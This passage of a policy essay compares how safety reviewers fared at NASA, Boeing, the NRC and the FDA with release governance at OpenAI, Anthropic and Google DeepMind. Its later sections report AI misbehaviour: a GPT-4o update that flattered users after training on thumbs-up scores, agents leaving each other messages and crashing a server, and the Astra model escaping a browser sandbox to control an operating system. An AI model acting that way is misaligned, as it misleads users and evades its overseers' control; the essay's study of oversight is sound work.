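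In its chapter on the "silent safety programme", the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the prelaunch teleconference. The chief engineer at NASA headquarters was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Marshall's reliability staff answered to the director who oversaw development of the hardware.

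These staff had missed a pattern that they could have seen without inside knowledge of the rockets. Only one O-ring in the joints between booster sections had shown a problem in the first nine shuttle flights, but from the tenth flight onwards more than half the missions had O-ring problems. Marshall's director of reliability admitted that the data "just jumps off the page" once someone assembles it, but nobody had done so. Three years before the accident, the safety director at another NASA centre had proposed cutting the problem reports that projects sent to the shuttle programme's managers, because he thought the old requirements were unproductive.

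Outside reviewers also missed the problem with the booster joints. Congress had set up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. Its members, nine at most, examined subjects ranging from landing gear to spare parts, but the commission found no sign that they had ever looked into the joints.

### Columbia and the safety staff who had to be bought

The commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA created an office at headquarters within months, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), it issued policy and advice and did not run the safety work. The safety staff at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check, so the programmes in effect decided how much safety work to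 buy. Congress's auditors had objected to this arrangement in 1990, but NASA had not changed it. One safety manager in Houston held four roles across the shuttle programme, the space centre and headquarters, so headquarters was relying on him to assess his own work independently.

In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit a wing. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted photographs of the damage but didn't get them. They estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, though the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Columbia broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died.

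Seventeen years of reform had put safety staff in the meetings this time, but they said very little. The board said they might have kept quiet because they depended on the shuttle programme for resources and couldn't carry out detailed analysis of their own. They could either approve the programme's work or argue against people who nearly always had more information.

The board compared NASA with organisations that had better safety records. The US Navy had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It separates the engineers who own the safety requirements from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and those managers can't relax a requirement on their own. The head of the reactor programme serves for at least eight years, which is long enough to outlast most disputes over deadlines. The board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit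 that independently checks Air Force launches. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for those rockets and 14.6 percent for commercial ones, and credited the checks with much of the difference. But the two groups may have differed in their rockets, payloads and budgets, so the figures can't show how much the checks contributed. Choosing successful organisations and listing their habits is also a weak method, because failed organisations may have had the same habits.

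Even so, the board's main proposal dealt with specific failures. The board wanted a technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. This authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently check that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only it could grant waivers, so a project manager like Mulloy could no longer waive requirements for his own hardware.

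The board also found that NASA's system safety engineers were too far removed from mainstream engineering to influence the shuttle's design, which is what supporters of embedded review would expect. It proposed giving power to engineers who understood the hardware rather than adding another layer of inspectors.

### What NASA built afterwards

NASA first gave the new authority to individual experts, known as warrant holders, whom headquarters chose and paid. About a year later, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres. This put the authority closer to the daily work but kept it outside the programme managers' chain of command. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes the later system, which has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, as carrying out the board's recommendation.

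Griffin (2013), in *The Role of Governance*, defends having two chains of command that meet only at the top. Programme managers want to finish on time and within budget, he argues, while engineers want to do things perfectly whatever the cost. If one group is in charge, its aim will dominate, and the project or the institution will suffer.

His example is a shuttle launch in 2006. NASA's safety director, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, refused to endorse the flight because foam might come off small ramps on the fuel tank. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reported that no shuttle had flown before with a system that NASA formally classed as an unacceptable risk. Most managers wanted to fly anyway and redesign the ramps later. Many of them had a safety concern of their own, which was making two major changes to the tank without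 a test flight in between. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported that O'Connor voted no partly to make sure the decision went to Griffin. After two days of discussions, Griffin decided to fly.

The shuttle came home safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, since Columbia's managers had also seen many flights survive foam strikes. But the person at the top knew about the objection, unlike in 1986, and the objectors put their names to it. Scolese was satisfied with the hearing he got. The new system let the objectors be heard but gave them no veto. Griffin was also under some schedule pressure himself, because he was committed to finishing the space station and retiring the shuttle by 2010.

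In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station. On the approach, several thrusters failed and the crew temporarily lost full control. Jared Isaacman, by then the head of NASA, wrote in February 2026 that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds", according to NASASpaceflight (2026). NASA wanted a second crew vehicle besides SpaceX's Dragon, and it now accepts that this goal influenced its engineering decisions. Witnesses told investigators that many people believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. More than thirty scheduled launch attempts had also worn people down.

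NASA had formal authority to certify the capsule, but it had chosen to supervise Boeing lightly, so its staff didn't know enough about the capsule to certify it properly. SpaceQ adds that overlapping roles left people unsure who could decide what, and that staff saw the leaders of both organisations as dismissive of dissent. After the flight, the programme at first investigated itself and declared no mishap, though the costs were a hundred times the threshold for the most serious category of mishap.

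NASA did bring Starliner home empty despite the continued advocacy for it, and another propulsion failure on the way down supported that choice. But this was about two decades after the Columbia board's report, and NASA had built its system of technical authorities partly to prevent such pressure. According to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026), no astronauts will fly in the capsule until 2028. Outsiders still can't judge all of the technical findings because, as The Space Review notes, NASA blacked out many details of what caused the leaks and thruster failures.

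### The 737 MAX and Boeing's own certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft but leaves much of the work to the manufacturers' employees, who know the designs better and far outnumber its own staff. Since the 2000s, the larger manufacturers have chosen and managed these employees themselves. At Boeing, these embedded reviewers represented the FAA in their certification work and had a legal duty to it, while Boeing decided their pay.

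Boeing was in a hurry to finish the 737 MAX because Airbus was already selling a rival, and Boeing wanted pilots to be able to switch to the new plane without simulator training. The MAX had software called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically. Late in development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it act on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

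Congressional investigators found that people at Boeing had noticed some of the danger. In 2015, a Boeing employee who worked on the FAA's behalf had asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, a delay that could be catastrophic. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this result but didn't report it to the agency. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual didn't know how powerful it had become.

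In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve each of these employees and introduced penalties for interfering with them. Boeing also changed who managed them. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress said this change had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for multiple violations. It said that in one of them, a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX that the representative had found did not meet the standards, because Boeing wanted to deliver it on schedule.

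The reforms therefore left the reviewers inside Boeing and tried to protect them there. Moving all the work to the FAA would free reviewers from pressure by Boeing's managers, but the agency would need engineers who understood new designs well enough to question a system's reliance on a single sensor. The history of MCAS suggests the agency had too few.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and the regulator with nothing to gain

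From 1954, US law required the Atomic Energy Commission to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. By the early 1970s, critics inside and outside the agency thought it favored promotion over regulation. Public hearings on emergency reactor cooling revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted the safety rules and that their superiors had discouraged them from saying so. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

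The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no reactors to build or sell, so its separation from promotion is more complete than anything NASA or the FAA attempted. Attitudes changed more slowly. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy had survived at the NRC, which isn't surprising, because many of its staff had come from its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission.

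Concern for a company's finances could also influence a regulator that had no duty to promote the industry. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so inspectors could look for cracks, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a desire to spare the owner money had strongly influenced the decision.

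The more common complaint today is that nuclear regulators are too cautious. Everyone will blame a regulator for approving a plant that melts down, but few people will notice if it delays a safe one for five years. A regulator that gets no credit for cheap or clean electricity has little reason to weigh it against a remote risk. Yet when a utility burns coal because it can't build a reactor, people die from the polluted air, although nobody can identify which deaths it caused. This is the best argument against giving a reviewer no stake in the benefits. It applies to AI as well, since people also lose out when a useful model is delayed, and a safety reviewer may never hear about it.

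The record only partly supports the complaint that the NRC is too cautious. The first reactor that the NRC had licensed from the beginning started commercial operation in 2023, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, 48 years after the agency was created. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing the design and application for its small reactor. But utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders in the 1970s as electricity demand grew more slowly and interest rates rose. NuScale's first project collapsed in 2023, after the NRC had approved the design, because the power would have cost too much. Over-caution may have added to these costs, but the number of reactors never built doesn't show how many the NRC stopped.

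Congress and the White House have nevertheless accepted much of the criticism. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power or its benefits to society. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application, reconsider its assumptions about low doses of radiation, and finish a wholesale revision of its rules by November 2026. The following month he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

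Asking a regulator to count benefits corrects a gap in what it considers, whereas a deadline limits how long it can deliberate, and removing a commissioner warns the others against disagreeing with the president. It will take years to learn whether a regulator can be made to count benefits without the risks of the other two changes, because serious reactor accidents are so rare that even a weaker regulator could go a decade without one.

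Griffin's arrangement at NASA avoided part of this problem. His safety engineers could be as cautious as they liked because someone above them had to weigh their objection against the benefits of flying. After 1974, nobody below the president and Congress was responsible for weighing safety objections against the benefits of nuclear power.

### Vioxx and the drug deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether drugs can go on sale and watches for harm afterwards. In the early 2000s its Office of New Drugs decided whether to approve drugs and also made the final decisions about them after approval. A smaller Office of Drug Safety studied side effects but could only advise. If it found a serious problem, it had to persuade the people who had approved the drug, a situation close to the one in Staw's experiments.

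The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial published the next year found that people taking it had several times as many heart attacks as people taking an older drug. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart. The FDA couldn't order a change to the label, and it took until April 2002 to agree on new wording with the company. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another of its own trials confirmed the danger.

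That November David Graham, a scientist in the drug safety office, told the Senate that his superiors had pressed him to soften a study linking high doses of Vioxx to heart attacks. He estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. The estimate depends on how many people took each dose and on the risk he assigned to it, and FDA officials disputed his account of how they had treated him. He also complained that the office that would have to admit a mistake controlled the response to the evidence, and that complaint didn't depend on his estimate or on how he had been treated.

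In February 2005 an FDA advisory committee voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, though Merck never brought it back. The *New York Times* then reported that ten of the committee's members had ties to companies that made this type of drug. Without their votes, the committee would have opposed Vioxx's return 14 to 8.

The Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, reviewed the drug safety system in 2006. It recommended that safety staff join the teams that review new drugs and share authority with the approving office over what happened after a drug went on sale. It did not recommend moving drug safety to a separate agency. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require further studies and label changes. That power was probably more important than any reorganisation, because without it even a determined safety office would have had to negotiate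 with Merck in 2002.

The FDA was separate from the drug companies but still came to face deadlines. In the 1980s patients and manufacturers complained that it was too slow, and AIDS activists protested outside its headquarters. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return it promised to decide on most applications by fixed dates. For the first ten years it couldn't spend these fees on monitoring drugs after approval, so the money strengthened drug review but not the work of finding mistaken approvals.

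Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, examined how review deadlines affected drug approvals. Approvals clustered in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times. Because withdrawals are rare, the first estimate was very imprecise, and the data were consistent with anything from 1.3 to 27.8 times the odds.

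FDA staff replied that the study had misclassified some drugs, and their own analysis didn't find the same danger. Carpenter's group corrected its data and said the pattern remained. Later work gives that pattern some support. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new treatments approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third had a later safety event, and the rate was 1.9 times as high among those approved close to the deadline.

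None of these researchers could assign deadlines at random. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and may also cause more trouble no matter when the agency approves them, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but 1.9 is a more believable figure than 5.5. If even part of the effect is real, a deadline can cause some of the harm that people usually attribute to a financial interest. An AI company would have the same problem if it gave its reviewers complete independence but only nine days to test a model.

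### Formal separation and real authority

Reviewers in all four industries had some independence on paper when things went wrong, but they lacked something they needed in order to use it. NASA's safety staff in 2003 had no money or analysts of their own, Boeing's certifiers depended on Boeing for their pay, and the FDA's drug safety office could not act on what it found. Asking who had last delayed a launch or a delivery, and what had happened to that person afterwards, might have revealed most of these weaknesses, none of which would have appeared on an organisation chart.

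Boisjoly and the engineer who asked about the sensor worked for the companies whose products they doubted. The outsiders, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and the FAA, knew less and missed faults that people closer to the work had seen. This supports having reviewers near the work, but not letting the people in charge of the schedule decide what to do about the reviewers' warnings.

However, these four cases were chosen because they are famous, so they can't show that separation prevents accidents. Disasters lead to public inquiries, which look for warnings and nearly always find some. Nobody holds an inquiry when an engineer objects to a launch and it goes well, so the record can't show how often objectors are wrong. It also leaves out most of the accidents that separate reviewers prevented and most of the useful products they delayed for no good reason.

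The effects of the reforms are also hard to judge, because each organisation changed its technology, budget and leaders along with its reporting lines after its disaster, and there was no similar unreformed organisation to compare it with. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but it had flown 87 successful missions in a row between Challenger and Columbia, when its safety staff still depended on the programme for funding.

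## How AI developers decide on releases and how objections have fared

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in September and December 2023, so AI developers have a much shorter record than NASA or the FDA. At OpenAI the chief executive can overrule the reviewers, and a board committee can overrule the chief executive. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published less about who can reverse a decision to release.

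| Developer | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer; outside reviewers for some Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together, under the 2025 rules | The board; a separate trust can elect most of its members |
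| Google DeepMind | Internal councils of senior staff | The same councils | Not specified |

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what it can do. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI research. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. After reading a report on the safeguards, the panel can recommend release, ask for more testing, or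 call for stronger safeguards.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. That person also appoints the panel's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without hearing from the panel. Panel members who keep recommending delay therefore depend for reappointment on the executive whose launches they want to delay. However, any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the panel's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, which makes it harder to overrule the panel quietly.

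The board committee is further from the release team, though it was not at first. When OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee, Sam Altman was a member, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The company also promised a contract giving the committee an "effective approval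 right" over its safety and security decisions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security matters, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

Formally, the committee is a stronger check than NASA's safety staff were before Columbia, but it may share their weakness. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and policy advocates who had criticised the restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors. Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting from a trial in May, wrote that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but those people work for the company the committee is supposed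 to check.

Kolter was also the only director who did not sit on both boards, though OpenAI had promised to add another by late October 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who tested advanced models at the American government's testing centre. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so the committee now has a second member who is separate from that board.

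In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy laws in California and the EU. It requires staff to write down why they consider a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform this justification, but the chief executive still decides. The board committee sees important changes to the document.

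Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer framework a watered-down version of the older one, because it doesn't promise to stop developing a Critical model and makes outside evaluation optional. OpenAI (2026) in effect replied when it published the newer framework, describing the older one as still the foundation of its approach. The newer framework is stricter in defining severe incidents, with a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, while the promise to halt development appears only in the older, voluntary one.

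### Anthropic's change of mind about pausing

Anthropic used to promise to hold back a model until it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, lists what the company will do alone and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will follow the second list only if it is confident that its rivals are doing the same. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research.

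The argument may be correct, but any release team could use it. A reviewer who finds that a model is dangerous now has to show that holding it back would do some good, which is much harder than showing that the model fails a test. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, whereas a stopping rule would require it to pause.

Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports in place of the old promise. They describe what its models can do, how they could cause catastrophic harm, what protections exist and whether the benefits to the world justify the remaining risk. Counting benefits avoids the problem of the nuclear regulator that gets no credit for the electricity reactors produce. However, the people who estimate a new model's benefits also made the model, so they have strong reasons to be optimistic.

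The Responsible Scaling Officer makes sure the company follows the policy. Under the 2025 rules, this officer and the chief executive jointly made the final decision on a model and told the board. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. Someone with those roles understands the models and is difficult to ignore, but is hardly separate from the people building them.

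The more independent check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of its directors. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. This addresses part of the problem seen in Gujarat, where polluting plants picked their own auditors. These powers don't give the trust or the reviewers a veto over a release.

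Anthropic has also been open about how its rules work in practice. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one set of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it then extended the limit to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this decision required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than its predecessor. This is a sensible way to handle a threshold that is hard to measure, because the reviewer doesn't have to convince others that the model has crossed it.

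Google DeepMind's rules are less specific. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils that might approve the company's response when a model neared a dangerous level of ability. It did not specify which council would do so in a given case or who would settle a disagreement. The outside reviewers of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case had trouble working out whether anyone had used the case to make a decision.

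### Scoring twelve companies' rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compares the written rules of twelve developers with standards from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It uses 65 weighted criteria in four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each company on each criterion, so readers can check all 780 judgements.

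Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most of the companies could have improved a great deal without developing new practices.

Governance, which includes board oversight, had the widest gap between the median score (20 percent) and the score a company would have earned by combining its peers' best practices (75 percent). Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which checks whether staff follow the company's rules. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. At most of the companies, Stelling and colleagues could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto.

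These figures measure what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than that. They also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and that scoring takes judgement. Their benchmark comes from an earlier paper by some of the same people. OpenAI's framework predates its agreements with the attorneys general, so it omits the board committee's most important power. Anthropic's top score is for a policy it rewrote two months later. The scoring is still good evidence that few developers had promised anyone outside the release team a clear power to stop a launch.

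### Two early cases

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve such releases, but it had not reviewed this one. The episode became widely known in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo described it to the *New York Times*. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not approved the test beforehand.

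Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that the model itself had not been a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". That seems a fair assessment. No reviewer had the chance to object to the test in India, so none was overruled. A safety board that learns about a release afterwards gives no more protection than the safety representative who was not invited to the Challenger teleconference.

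OpenAI's safety staff tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before its launch in May 2024. In July the *Washington Post* reported that they had felt pressed to fit the tests into about a week, to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had already set. Some complained that invitations to the launch party had gone out before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests said they were sufficient but conceded that this was not the best way to work.

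No catastrophe followed GPT-4o's release, but this is weak evidence that the tests were adequate, because the model may never have been capable of causing one. The harm was more likely to the testing process, because staff who believe the release date is fixed have little reason to spend their few days looking for a fault that would take a month to understand. The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted the following year doesn't set a minimum time for testing.

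### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI overruled its own testers to release an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI explained in early May how this had happened. During training, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and the new score weakened the effect of the one that had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

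The model then passed most of its reviews. It did well on standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. But several expert testers who had spent time talking to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch it measured sycophancy, although some OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable measurements and its testers' doubts. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision. It also maintained that the testers had not specifically identified sycophancy. The *New York Times* later reported that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had given a clearer warning that the update was too sycophantic, and that OpenAI had relied on the measurements anyway. In both accounts, people who used the model had doubts, and the company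 gave those doubts less weight than its measurements.

Roger Boisjoly was in the same position the night before the Challenger launch, because he had no figures either. A manager with no attachment to OpenAI's update could have looked at the same results and approved it, since the tests didn't check for the fault, so the decision can be explained without a blinded champion. Royer's account of Essilor fits better on this point, because the company had no standard for scratch resistance and so couldn't fail its own lens. A separate reviewer would have helped only if allowed to stop a launch based on an impression.

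OpenAI changed its process in roughly that direction. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release even when it could not measure them precisely and other metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

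OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework only ten days before the update. The framework would not have caught the problem, because it covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, which are far more severe than those of a flattering chatbot. The board committee has a wider remit. Kolter told the Associated Press that its concerns covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including harm to people's mental health (Fortune, 2025). But a committee of part-time directors is unlikely to notice that a routine update feels wrong unless someone who has used it tells them.

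### Delays and disputed releases since then

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed for the second time the release of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman as wanting time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, so a warning after release would have been useless. OpenAI released the model about a month later. Outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer asked for the delay or Altman came up with it himself.

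In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated High for hacking. Its framework calls for protection against the model itself misbehaving when staff use such a model widely inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of launching without that protection and so breaking California law. OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law and that the requirement applied only to models that can also act alone for long periods. The framework mentions such autonomy in the same table row as the requirement, but in the description of the risk rather than the safeguards. OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and benefited from the more lenient interpretation.

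Warnings preceded that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, but staff did not treat them as reasons to stop. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May that AI agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other messages, but didn't understand what this meant. On 27 June, investigators linked suspicious activity to a security test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. No published account shows whether anyone told the board committee about these events at the time.

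Astra is the clearest case of an assessment slowing a model's release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the government it planned to delay the release.

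The framework's threshold may have mattered less than this sequence suggests. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which it scores a model on practice tasks, for two weeks. The pause appears to have ended by the time the company disclosed it on 18 August, so it probably began before the finding about Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that a company representative told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face break-in. But in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused in the aftermath of the break-in to harden its systems. It seems that an accident first led OpenAI to stop the training, and the threshold then helped keep some of the work on hold.

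OpenAI also interpreted its stopping rule leniently. Under the framework, it should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It had expected to write that standard before any model got that far, but had not done so before Astra. On the same day as its preliminary finding, OpenAI announced a list of stricter controls and let work that satisfied them continue. Arguably, this list was the missing specification. Not For Private Gain describes the measures as improvised, which is also true, and a company can more easily meet a standard it writes for a model it already wants to release than one it wrote beforehand.

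OpenAI said that the new monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored, and that the security changes caused expensive delays to research. On 28 August the company restarted the large training run it had paused. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, after the model used previously unknown flaws in tests to break out of a well-protected web browser and take full control of an operating system.

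In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. The model refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. In tests that tempted models to attack the systems around them instead of doing the assigned task, the predecessor attempted this 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but about one hacking request in twelve still got past the model's own training and had to be caught by other filters. OpenAI was still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards when it announced its conclusion.

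OpenAI has since released Astra. At launch it planned to limit the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, and it warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Releasing models with restrictions has become common. Anthropic released a safer version of its most capable hacking model, Mythos, in June 2026, and Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research, called the approach "deliberately more conservative". Restricting a model lets a reviewer win part of an argument, and an executive may accept restrictions more readily than a delay. Restrictions also make objections hard to count, because a limited launch can be either a concession to the reviewers or a way to bypass them.

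Sometimes the pressure came from outside the company. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that the American government had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns.

### Objections that nobody hears about

When the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that many other times its requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model. The company had not resisted. OpenAI has not published which models these were, what worried the committee or what changed as a result.

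Companies have some good reasons for this secrecy. Describing a fault could help people exploit it, and staff may object more freely if they don't expect to read about their objections later. But secrecy distorts the public record much as inquiries after disasters do, because journalists and courts look for objections that failed, while companies publicize the delays that make them look careful. Outsiders can't learn whether a company's reviewers tend to be right.

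Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee used its powers in the annual report required by its agreement with California. A count of delays would help, but readers would also need to know how many releases the committee reviewed and how many it allowed despite doubts. Without those figures, it is hard to interpret the absence of resistance from OpenAI's executives. They may respect the committee, or the committee may ask for a delay only when they are already willing to wait.

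## Where the comparison between product adoption and model release fails

Research on champions comes from companies choosing and developing ordinary products, so even a full record of overruled objections wouldn't show that its findings apply to AI releases. Releasing a model differs from that work in several ways. Some of these differences weaken the case for separate review, while others strengthen it or suggest that review should start earlier.

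### Adopters and producers

In Rogers's account, a champion persuades an organisation to adopt something that it will use itself, so the organisation suffers if the innovation is bad. A release team works for the producer and wants to offer a model to other people. This makes it more like the agencies whose pro-innovation bias Rogers thought understandable, given their business. One would expect a seller to favour its own product even without a theory of blinded champions.

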